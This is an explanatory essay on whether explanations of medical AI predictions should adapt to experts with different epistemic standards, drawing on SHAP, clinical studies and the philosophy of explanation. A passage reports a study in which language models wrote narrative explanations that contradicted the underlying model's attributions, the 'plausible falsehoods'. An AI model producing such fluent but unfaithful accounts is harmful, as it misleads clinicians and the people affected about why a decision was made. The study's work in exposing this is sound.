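# Should explanations of AI predictions adapt to the epistemic standards of experts who disagree?

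## What is an explanation of an AI prediction, and what would it mean to adapt it?

An explanation of an AI prediction is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced that prediction. Hospitals, banks and employers now use predictive models that nobody can read line by line, and the people who have to act on a prediction usually want a reason to accept it. The field that tries to supply these reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI. A generic explanation is the same for every expert, while an adaptive explanation changes to suit the recipient. The obvious reason to adapt an explanation is that recipients differ in job or training. A harder case is when two recipients are equally knowledgeable but disagree about what counts as a good reason.

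### From a prediction to an explanation

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a number. In a hospital, the facts might be vital signs, laboratory results and age, and the number is often the probability of some event in the next few hours. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* gives an example from one child's journey. One model returned a probability of 0.91 for an adverse respiratory event, which happened, and another returned 0.18 for an adverse cardiovascular event, which did not. The probabilities alone don't explain the predictions, and a clinician would learn nothing from tracing the arithmetic in a large model, where hundreds of inputs may pass through millions of parameters.

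Developers therefore tend to add a second algorithm after training, solely to probe the first. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that the remedy for an opaque technical system is another technical layer. The second algorithm most often produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. The common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. SHAP divides the difference among the inputs: age added 2 percentage points, blood pressure added 4, and current medication subtracted 1.

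SHAP gets such scores by averaging. A toy model might predict a patient's risk from two inputs, breathing rate and blood lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissue runs short of oxygen). With neither input known, the prediction is the average risk, 10%. With lactate alone it is 16%, with breathing rate alone 12%, and with both 22%. Lactate therefore adds 6 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its score is the mean, 8. Breathing rate adds 2 or 6, so its score is 4. The two scores sum to 12 points, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every combination of them, or approximates that average when there are too many combinations.

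These scores describe the model, which may be wrong about the body. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma had fewer complications in its training data because doctors treat them aggressively. An attribution that scored asthma as protective would have been accurate about the model but wrong about the disease. Martens and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two questions a rejected borrower might ask: "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?"

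Attribution is one of several forms of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. For example, a refused loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been $200 higher. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. A free-text explanation gives the reasons in prose, now usually written by a large language model.

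Somebody has to choose which explanation of a prediction to give. Philosophers have competing theories of what makes an explanation good, and the technical literature does not settle the question. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, stress that one decision on one input almost always has many possible explanations, and that a complete one, the whole model plus its training data, would be too much for anyone to understand. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, half of them doctors and half nurses, a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three contributing factors. The clinicians saw two versions of the list, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, the first method put the vital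 sign that had set off the alarm at the top, and the second left it out. This did not much trouble the clinicians, provided that the alert was accurate. However, every alert in the exercise was accurate, so none of them had to deal with conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its recipient. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates the two because a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations behind the output.

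*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) shows how far a narrative explanation can depart from the predictive model it describes. The researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as bad credit risk and staff turnover, and computed SHAP scores for 400 people with an unfavorable result. They then had five language models turn each person's three largest scores into a narrative, and compared the narratives with the scores. In the turnover data, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favor every time it appeared among those scores. GPT-4o-mini, one of the smaller language models, wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the ground that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That is a sensible view of employees in general but false of this predictive model, and the paper calls such a statement a plausible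 falsehood. Of the errors of direction, 86% presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result, which is what a reader expects to find in a rejection letter. Some narratives for students who had never failed a class cited past difficulties in their record. The smaller language models misdescribed 51 to 59% of the favorable factors in this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed only 3%.

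The asthma model is the reverse case. A faithful attribution would have seemed absurd to any chest physician, which would have been useful because the model was in fact faulty.

Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a diagnosis explained in technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the bad reasoning. So a system that keeps altering an explanation until a given expert finds it convincing makes it more plausible to that expert, but may not make it more faithful.

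### Dr A and Dr B

This case is invented, but its tool resembles the one Rahman and colleagues showed to their clinicians. A model gives a ward patient a 40% chance of deteriorating within eight hours, against an average of 10%. SHAP attributes 14 percentage points of the increase to a fast breathing rate, 11 to raised lactate and 7 to age, and subtracts 2 for normal blood pressure. Two doctors see the same screen and the same chart. Dr A accepts a prediction when a bodily mechanism supports it, meaning some process in this patient that would lead to the predicted event. Dr B accepts a prediction only when it is supported by outcome statistics, meaning figures on what happened to earlier patients. Both doctors are competent, can read the attribution, and know physiology and statistics. They also have the same facts about the patient.

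Dr A and Dr B differ in their epistemic standards, which are their rules for what counts as evidence, how much it weighs, and when it is enough to believe something. More formally, Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, treats a set of standards as a function from bodies of evidence to doxastic states (believing, suspending judgment, being 78% confident) that the person takes to be truth-conducive. Roughly, she expects it to leave her confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. One can picture the function as a list of rules of the form "given this evidence, believe that", or, in Bayesian terms, as the person's prior and conditional probabilities. Given the same chart, Dr A's function and Dr B's produce different degrees of belief.

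Schoenfield holds that more than one such function can be reasonable, a view known as permissivism. Paleontologists who read the same journals disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that all but one camp are irrational. Her opponents think that a body of evidence allows only one rational response. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that her appeal to standards does not answer the charge that permissivism makes belief arbitrary, though a different appeal to standards might do better. A hospital faces the problem whichever side is right, because its doctors already have different standards.

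Those standards depend partly on an expert's interpretive framework, the concepts and background theory the expert uses to make sense of a finding. When lactate is raised, Dr A thinks of tissue short of oxygen, while Dr B thinks of past patients with the same value and what happened to them. Mattioli and colleagues apply a related idea, Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigm, to explanation methods. They argue that a method developed in one paradigm may have no meaningful use in a field founded on another. Their evidence comes from the papers that introduced the methods, so it applies to how experts read a finding only by analogy.

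Both doctors' positions have support in the literature. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, imagine an alert that gives a patient a 73% probability of sepsis within six hours. They argue that if the patient looks stable, the right response depends on why the model raised the alarm. It may have detected an early change in the vital signs, or it may have reacted to a medication list that resembles those of septic patients. On the other side, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) recounts Alex London's argument comparing AI tools with drugs. Clinicians do not always know precisely how a drug works, but well-designed studies of patient outcomes can still justify its use.

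Medicine's formal rankings of evidence favor Dr B's position. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, point out that the 2011 Oxford scale puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of its five levels. They would prefer to consider mechanisms alongside statistics, partly because trials can mislead, and they cite a randomized trial that linked shorter hospital stays to prayers said years later. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, had already argued, against a 2007 paper by two of the same authors, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, that the trial's flaws can be identified on statistical grounds alone, and that mechanisms have a poor record of their own. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs on physiological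 grounds until controlled studies suggested that the drugs were useless or harmful. Howick would still accept a mechanism as evidence where its problems can be overcome. This dispute is about whether treatments work, which is a causal question. A prediction can be accurate without any causal link, so the dispute applies to Dr A and Dr B only by analogy.

### Wording, selection and standards

A system designed to suit both doctors could change three things, whether it learned their preferences by asking them or by watching what they did.

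Adapting wording means changing vocabulary, length or format while keeping the content. Dr A might get the four factors as a bar chart and Dr B as a sentence with percentages, but both versions would contain the same claims. Few people object to this, and the gains can be large. In tests of the clinical system *NEURON* (2026), raw SHAP output was a complete account of the model's drivers but scored only 0.270 for sensemaking, against 0.793 for prose narratives. The narratives covered 94% of the attribution, so they left out a little content, and a language model that does the rewriting can also introduce plausible falsehoods. These are faults of execution, and checking the text against the attribution scores can catch them.

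Much of the published work on adapting explanations fits them to the reader's role and knowledge. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort readers into developers, operators, validators and subjects, according to their knowledge of the domain, their knowledge of the technology and their goals. Dr A and Dr B are both operators with the same knowledge and goal, so under this scheme they would get the same explanation.

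The dispute is over the other two kinds of change. Adapting selection means changing which question the explanation answers or which evidence it shows. A person who asks why usually has an alternative in mind, called the foil. Dr A may wonder why the patient is at risk now rather than this morning, and the answer is that the patient's breathing rate and lactate have both risen since. Dr B may wonder why the model flagged this patient rather than the one in the next bed, who breathes just as fast, and the answer is the lactate and the patient's age. Both answers are true but incomplete. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes that a system should pick whichever fact it has least reason to think the user knows or agrees with. But the proposal is for devices in the home, and the paper warns that medical and legal explanations may need to be consistent across users. Martens and colleagues illustrate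 the risk with a lender who tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have won approval, but not that being a man would have done so too. On the ward, a system could leave out the patient's normal blood pressure, the one factor that counted against the prediction.

Adapting to an expert's standards means changing the kind of support the system gives for its prediction, such as a mechanism, a trial statistic or a similar past case. Dr A would read that an infection may be starving the tissues of oxygen, that lactate is building up and making the blood more acidic, and that the patient is breathing faster to compensate. Dr B would read that of 1,000 earlier patients with scores near 40%, 390 deteriorated within eight hours. These explanations may have only the prediction in common, and neither is derived from the attribution. The model may have reached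 its prediction without using the mechanism Dr A reads about. Dr B's explanation describes the tool's track record, so it would be the same for every patient with that score. The kind of check against SHAP scores that Van den Bulck and colleagues ran could not verify either explanation. The hospital would need separate evidence that the mechanism is at work in this patient and that the statistic holds for patients like this one.

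Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, come close to endorsing a change of this kind. As they describe it, XAI answers "How did the algorithm decide?", and they propose a companion, Explanatory AI, to answer "Why does this make sense?". It would draw on medical reasoning and care protocols, adapt to the user, and prioritize contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate. They leave open how to keep such explanations faithful. For their fieldwork, they interviewed six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care, whom they selected for differences in qualification and language. These interviews are evidence about people who, unlike Dr A and Dr B, differ in how much they know.

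## What are experts disagreeing about when they disagree?

Dr A and Dr B have the same facts and equal knowledge, so they can disagree only because their standards differ. Real experts also disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as misreading a chart, and giving everyone the same clearer explanation would settle many of those disagreements. Adapting an explanation to an expert's standards is worth considering only for the disagreements that remain.

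### Sources of disagreement

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes an early scheme by Mumpower and Stewart that separates three sources of disagreement: ideology, venality or incompetence; gaps in information; and different definitions of the problem. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) adds disputes over how much weight to give a piece of evidence, which risks are acceptable and what matters to the patient. It discusses clinicians who disagree with an AI system, but two clinicians can disagree in the same ways. To decide how to explain a prediction, it is enough to distinguish slips, different information, vague categories, different values or thresholds, and different epistemic standards.

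Disagreements caused by slips are the easiest to deal with. For example, a tired doctor might read a lactate of 4.1 as 1.4 and dismiss the alert. An explanation that lists raised lactate among its main factors would prompt any reader to recheck the chart.

Experts may also have different information. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient. The system has the scan, but Dr Parker has also seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's worries about bleeding. A generic explanation that listed the system's inputs would show Dr Parker which facts the system lacked but could not supply them, so Dr Parker would still have to combine the two sets of evidence.

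Vague categories produce disagreements that are partly about what words mean. If an alert predicts "deterioration", one doctor may think of a transfer to intensive care and another of cardiac arrest. Defining the term in the explanation would clear up this confusion, although any definition leaves some borderline cases unclear.

Differences in values are harder to remove, because the experts may already agree about the prediction. Suppose two doctors accept that a patient has a 40% chance of deteriorating, and must decide whether to call the intensive care team. Let p be the probability of deterioration, M the harm of missing it and N the harm of a needless call. On a simple calculation, a doctor should call when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which means when p exceeds N / (N + M). A doctor who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a needless call should call at anything above 20%, while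 one who thinks they are equally bad should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. Explaining the 40% will not resolve this disagreement, though a hospital can set a common threshold. Agreeing to be cautious would not resolve it either, because experts can be cautious about different harms. Pozzi and colleagues point out that in the lung clot case, the system and Dr Parker could both be risk-averse, one about a fatal clot and the other about a major bleed.

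Experts can still have different epistemic standards after all these repairs. A better generic explanation might still satisfy both Dr A and Dr B if it included a mechanism and a track record. But sometimes only one kind of support exists, or the two conflict, and then the doctors will disagree about whether to accept the prediction.

### Measured disagreement

An outsider can't easily tell which of these sources is causing a disagreement. Sleep medicine offers unusually detailed evidence because technologists use a shared manual to label every 30 seconds of a night's recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. The evidence is about labels, so it applies to whether experts accept AI predictions only by analogy.

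Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 36 sleep technologists and assigned three to each of 12 recordings. Working independently at first, the three disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%). They then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. Each saw the others' labels and reasons under pseudonyms and had to cite at least one guideline rule for their own verdict. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes were still unresolved. The rest ended in agreement, but the reviewers could see how the votes stood and there was no comparison group, so some reviewers may simply have joined the majority.

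Part of the disagreement came from differences in what the technologists had on their screens. Panels whose members applied different frequency filters to the signal disagreed more often. In an earlier pilot meeting, three technologists sometimes agreed as soon as someone adjusted the display. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was whether panel members cited different features of the signal. When only some members mentioned slow waves, which mark deep sleep, the odds of deadlock were about 167 times as high. That figure is inflated because technologists naturally cite slow waves when they vote for deep sleep and not when they vote for a lighter stage. The pattern still suggests that these experts disagreed about how to apply shared rules to an ambiguous signal. Rival views about what counts as evidence would have shown up differently, for instance as a refusal to accept the rules.

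Later work supports that reading. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a 2022 meta-analysis that put kappa at 0.76 for sleep staging overall but only 0.24 for stage N1, the passage from waking into sleep. Two reviewers in *Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* averaged 0.71. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), three scorers with at least ten years' experience trained together on the manual before they began. They reached 0.932 over 28,291 segments, and 0.867 even for N1. Agreement was lower, at 0.859, for patients with severe sleep apnea, whose sleep is badly broken up. Three scorers at one hospital are a small sample, but the gap between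 their scores and the earlier ones suggests that joint training can remove much of the disagreement over vague categories.

Many expert disagreements also have little effect on care. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) asked experts 469 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The experts disagreed on 64, and only 12 of those disagreements were clinically significant. Some developers preserve experts' differences by training a separate model on each expert's labels.

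### Disagreement about explanations

Two recent panels come closer to the case of Dr A and Dr B, because their members judged explanations. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave four hospital specialists pairs of explanations for 50 predictions of death in intensive care. One explanation in each pair drew on a feature attribution that scored single measurements, and the other drew on labeled clinical patterns, such as worsening kidney injury, that the researchers had extracted from the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned both into short paragraphs. The specialists chose which explanation better identified clinical concepts, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which was more faithful to the analysis behind it. They could also call a tie.

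By majority vote, the specialists preferred the version with clinical patterns in 39 of the 50 comparisons on concepts and the attribution in 4. Yet they hardly agreed on individual cases, with a kappa of 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. Both results are possible because each specialist usually favored the patterns but made exceptions for different patients. On usefulness, the specialists also differed in their overall preferences. One chose the patterns 24 times and the attribution 5 times, while another chose each 22 times.

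Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the low agreement to borderline cases and to differences in how readily specialists call ties. On faithfulness, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none, which looks like a difference in threshold. The paper also reports that when two specialists both expressed a preference on concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. This is only slightly above the roughly 64% expected by chance, given how often each specialist favored the patterns overall.

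The other panel, in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), was more mixed. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists used five-point scales to rate explanations of what controllers did in response to forecasts, such as heating a greenhouse before it gets cold. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust. The researchers suggest that control theorists look for mathematical rigor while practitioners want simple explanations they can act on.

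That would be a difference in standards, or at least in what people want from an explanation. But the psychologists presumably knew less about control engineering than the engineers, so differences in knowledge could explain some of the spread. The panel agreed more when it compared methods directly. When asked which explanation better identified the root cause of an action, its members chose the new method over SHAP 71% of the time and over LIME, another attribution method, 68% of the time.

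Neither panel shows that experts hold stable, rival standards. To distinguish a standard from a momentary judgment, researchers would have to show the same expert the same pair of explanations twice, then ask why they chose as they did. The low agreement is still a reason not to assume that the explanation most experts prefer is better for every expert in every case.

### Explanation or validation

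The debate over whether doctors need explanations at all is a clearer clash of standards. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions. Under the Explanation View, clinicians are justified in using an opaque system's output only if they are offered an explanation of why the system produced it. Under the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Using a well-tested system that comes without explanations is therefore justified under the Validation View but not under the Explanation View.

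Defenders of validation start from Alex London's comparison between AI tools and drugs, then argue that the available explanations are poor. A heat map colors the regions of a scan that most influenced the output, but it does not identify what in those regions mattered. The doctor has to infer that, and will probably assume the model relied on the signs the doctor would have looked for. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model arrived at its output, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that such explanations must be wrong in this way.

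Holm replies to both objections that text accompanying a heat map can name the features that mattered, and that a simplified account can still explain. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out much about real gases but helps people understand how they behave. Holm's positive argument concerns decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example taken from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is accurate and what the side effects are, but cannot say why this operation is likely to do better than the alternatives, so the patient cannot give properly informed consent. Holm allows that validation alone may be enough for decisions that do not have to be shared in this way.

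The example shows that the patient needs a reason, but an explanation of the model may not provide one. An attribution might show that tumor size and the patient's age drove the ranking, but the patient wants to know why the operation would help. That is a question about the cancer, and a trial comparing the operations might answer it better. Dr A likewise wants to know what is happening in the patient's body, so Dr A's demand also differs from the Explanation View.

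Surveys of clinicians cannot settle the dispute, because a preference for explanations does not show that acting without them would be wrong. Participants in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) overwhelmingly favored transparency in a system for analyzing sleep recordings, and seven of eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. Developers, however, often leave explanations out. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of devices such as brain–computer interfaces and found that only 14 used an explicit explanation method.

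Trials could settle some of the disagreement by testing whether doctors make better decisions with explanations. A defender of validation would have to take the result seriously. Holm's argument would stand even if explanations did not improve decisions, because it is about what a doctor owes a patient, so the dispute is partly about values. It is also partly epistemic, because two people can accept the same accuracy figures and the same doubts about heat maps and still disagree about whether the figures justify accepting a prediction about a particular patient. A clearer heat map or a larger validation study would help one of them more than the other.

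### Can the same evidence support two conclusions?

According to Schoenfield's permissivism, two experts can share all their evidence, still disagree, and both be rational. Her opponents defend uniqueness, which rules this out for every kind of attitude toward a claim, whether belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a particular degree of confidence.

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) contains the best-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty, and equally permits the juror to believe that the defendant is innocent. The juror could study the evidence and reach one of these conclusions, or take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, the juror would end up with a belief that the evidence permits. If permissivism is true, White asks, what advantage does studying the evidence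 have as a way of getting to the truth? It plainly ought to have one, so he concludes that the evidence cannot be permissive in this way.

Schoenfield answers that the juror expects their own standards to lead to the truth but does not expect this of the pill, which could easily produce a belief that those standards rule out. So from the juror's point of view, studying the evidence is the better method. But White's worry may also apply to the standards themselves. Dr A might have acquired Dr B's standards by training at a different hospital. If Dr A grants that those standards would have been just as reasonable, it is not obvious why Dr A should expect their own standards, acquired by chance, to be more reliable.

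Thomas Kelly defends permissivism in a different way in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013). He draws on William James's observation that people forming beliefs aim both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. These aims conflict, since someone who believed nothing would make no errors but would miss every truth. If people can reasonably give the two aims different weights, then one expert may believe a claim while another suspends judgment on the same evidence. The argument works best for outright belief, because both experts might be 80% confident and differ only over whether 80% is enough to believe the claim. Choosing that threshold resembles choosing when to call the intensive care team, but it depends on how bad it is to be wrong or to miss a truth, regardless of what anyone then does about it.

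In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture, the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how such differences arise among scientists. He listed five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists share these values, but that the values don't dictate a choice because each is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centered system until Kepler drastically revised it, and it was inconsistent with the physics of its day. It was simpler in some respects, but calculating where a planet would be took no less work. Astronomers who cared about all of these things could therefore choose differently. Kuhn thought this was good for science, because a new theory needs supporters before the evidence for it is decisive.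 That benefit matters less on a hospital ward, where doctors have hours rather than decades to decide. Kuhn's account still fits many doctors better than the invented pair does, because most value both mechanisms and statistics but differ over which should prevail when the two conflict.

### What follows for adapting standards

If uniqueness is true, and Dr A and Dr B have the same evidence but different degrees of confidence in the prediction, at least one of them is making a mistake. A system that gives each doctor the kind of support they prefer may entrench that mistake when it should help the doctor correct it. But uniqueness is about what to believe given the evidence and leaves open how an explanation should present it. A system could start with a mechanism for Dr A and with outcome figures for Dr B, provided that both doctors eventually get everything relevant. If Dr A sees only the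 mechanism and Dr B only the figures, they no longer have the same evidence, and each might respond rationally to only half of what is available.

Permissivism strengthens the case for adapting explanations to experts' standards. If Dr A's demand for a mechanism is reasonable, Dr A may reject an accurate prediction because the system offers only statistics, and the hospital cannot blame faulty reasoning or a lack of training. But permissivists do not hold that every standard is reasonable. Few would defend a doctor who ignored all validation studies because of one memorable patient, so someone has to decide which standards the system will serve. The right adaptation also depends on how the experts differ. Dr A wants a different kind of support, whereas an expert of the sort Kelly describes may only want more support of the same kind.

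Even on the permissive view, a standard can be reasonable although nothing meets it. Dr A may be entitled to ask for a mechanism even when the hospital has no evidence of one.

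## Is a good explanation the same for every expert?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it. If it does not, a hospital should find the best explanation of the 40% prediction and give it to both Dr A and Dr B, changing at most the wording. If it does, an explanation may be good for Dr A but poor for Dr B.

### Accounts that leave out the audience

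Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model is the best-known account of explanation that leaves out the audience. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) describes an explanation as a deductive argument whose premises state general laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion states what happened. For example, when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow. The shadow's length follows from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry, whether or not a listener can do the trigonometry.

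Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, explain why later philosophers found this model too permissive. The same calculation can be run backward to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. The deduction also remains valid if we add an irrelevant premise about the weather. To supply what was missing, Wesley Salmon first proposed that a factor helps to explain an event only if it changes the event's probability. He later turned to the causal processes that bring the event about.

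Hempel and Salmon both accepted that audiences differ in what they find explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of general relativity, whose equations explain to a physicist why the sun bends starlight but mean nothing to most other people. Hempel and Salmon treated this difference as a fact about communication. They wanted to know what makes an explanation correct, whether or not a particular audience finds it explanatory.

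Salmon later adopted an idea of Peter Railton's that leaves room for some adaptation. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes the idea that every explanation people actually give corresponds to an "ideal explanatory text", which contains everything objectively relevant to the event. A remark is explanatory to the extent that it reduces a listener's uncertainty about what is in the text. A system could therefore adapt its selection by showing Dr A one passage and Dr B another, while keeping the text the same for both.

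But the hospital can't work out from these accounts what the text should contain. Erasmus and colleagues argue that one can explain a neural network's output in Hempel's way, by deducing it from the network's configuration and the input. Schuster and Boge, who discuss this proposal, doubt that a network amounts to a law. Even if it did, the deduction would be equally correct for both doctors and far too long for either to read. Salmon's change of mind complicates matters further, because his statistical account resembles Dr B's standards and his causal account resembles Dr A's. A hospital that believes in one correct explanation for everybody therefore still has to choose a theory of correctness.

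### The question behind the words

Pragmatic theories build the audience into the account. Peter Achinstein's version, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to someone. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from questions. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question a person is asking:

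- The topic is the fact that the person wants explained.
- The contrast class is the topic together with the alternatives that the person has in mind, which are the foils.
- The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

The words of a question seldom fix its topic, its foils and its relevance relation. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know why he didn't refuse, and the answer is then about his motives. The relevance relation can also vary, since "Why does the blood circulate?" may be a request for a cause (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). If P is the topic, the answer "because A" commits the speaker to P being true, the foils being false and A being true. In van Fraassen's view, the word "because" adds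 only that A is relevant to this question.

Suppose that both doctors ask, "Why is this patient's risk 40%?" They may have different foils. Dr A may want to know why the risk is higher than it was this morning, while Dr B may want to know why it is higher than the risk of the patient in the next bed. Once the doctors notice this difference, it is easy to remove, because Dr A can ask Dr B's question and accept the answer.

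Now suppose that both doctors have the same foil, the average risk of 10%, and differ only in their relevance relations. Dr A is asking for a bodily mechanism and Dr B for a track record, so they are asking different questions in the same words. Each may accept that the answer to the other's question is true but consider it irrelevant to their own.

Some philosophers doubt that foils are this important. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question, properly understood, are equivalent. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that foils are useful but denies that every explanation needs one, and points out that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. A rejected borrower who asks which small changes would have reversed the decision takes the lender's model for granted, so the answer will not show that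 the lender should have used a different model. Likewise, Dr B's comparison with the next bed cannot show that the model is unsuited to the whole ward.

### How far van Fraassen's theory fits the ward

Van Fraassen also describes how to judge an answer, though he is less confident about this than about the rest of his theory. His criteria are how probable A is, how strongly it favors the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other answers. An answer is worse if another makes it irrelevant. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so Janet's sex seems to help explain why it rejected her. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability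 that she was rejected, so the department is the better answer.

However, van Fraassen applies this test only between answers to the same question. If someone has asked for the physical process behind an event, a process is not a worse answer just because another sort of information makes it statistically irrelevant. If we treat the doctors' standards as different questions, then Dr B's figures could never count against Dr A's mechanism, even if the mechanism made no difference to the patient's chances once the figures were known. This is a serious drawback, because the doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs had the kind of physiological answer they wanted, and they were corrected only by evidence of another kind.

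Another difficulty is that, in van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises only when accepted background knowledge implies that its topic is true. In his example, an electrical conductor is warped, and nobody doubts that it is. Dr A and Dr B, however, have not yet accepted that the patient's risk is 40%. They both know that the model returned 40%, but neither a mechanism nor a track record explains why it did. They are asking for a reason to believe the prediction. A mechanism can provide one and can also explain the patient's decline if it happens, so it is easy to confuse justifying the prediction with explaining the decline.

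Van Fraassen argues in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, that explanatory power is a pragmatic virtue. If people care more about one sort of question than another, they have a reason to prefer a theory that answers the first sort, but no reason to think that theory more likely to be true. So an explanation of the 40% prediction that answers Dr A's question may be more useful to Dr A, but Dr A should not be more confident in the prediction merely because the explanation is of the preferred kind.

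### Three arguments for adapting

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that "explanation" covers several products, each with its own measure of success. A diagnostic explanation exposes the mechanism inside the model that led to an output, and an explication makes an output understandable to a person. An expectation explanation gives generalizations about how the model behaves, and a role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. The scheme is based on the idea that X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability, so different explanations identify different places to intervene. When an image classifier makes an error, someone who wants to know how it will treat similar images needs an explanation that cites features of the image, while someone who wants to retrain it needs one that cites the mix of labels in the training data.

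This is a good argument against judging every explanation by the same measure, but it applies less well to Dr A and Dr B. Yao is writing about people with different purposes, such as developers, regulators and the subjects of a decision, whereas the two doctors have the same purpose. Yao's explanations are also about the AI system and its use, while Dr A's question is about the patient's body. Schuster and Boge, who call their own position strongly pluralist, still hold that different methods should produce the same explanation in comparable contexts. Even then, the methods may all be wrong. A pluralist can accept different answers to different questions, but when two methods give different answers about which vital sign mattered most to the same alert, at least one may have described the model incorrectly.

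In *Nurturing Knowledge*, Candiotto, Growiec and colleagues (2025) use case studies from social science, neuroscience, medicine and the humanities to argue that different disciplines need fundamentally different types of explanation, so a universal approach to explainable AI will not work. They draw on virtue epistemology, which studies the abilities and character traits, such as open-mindedness, that make people good at acquiring knowledge. In their view, an explanation should cultivate the virtues of the community that uses it and reduce that community's vices.

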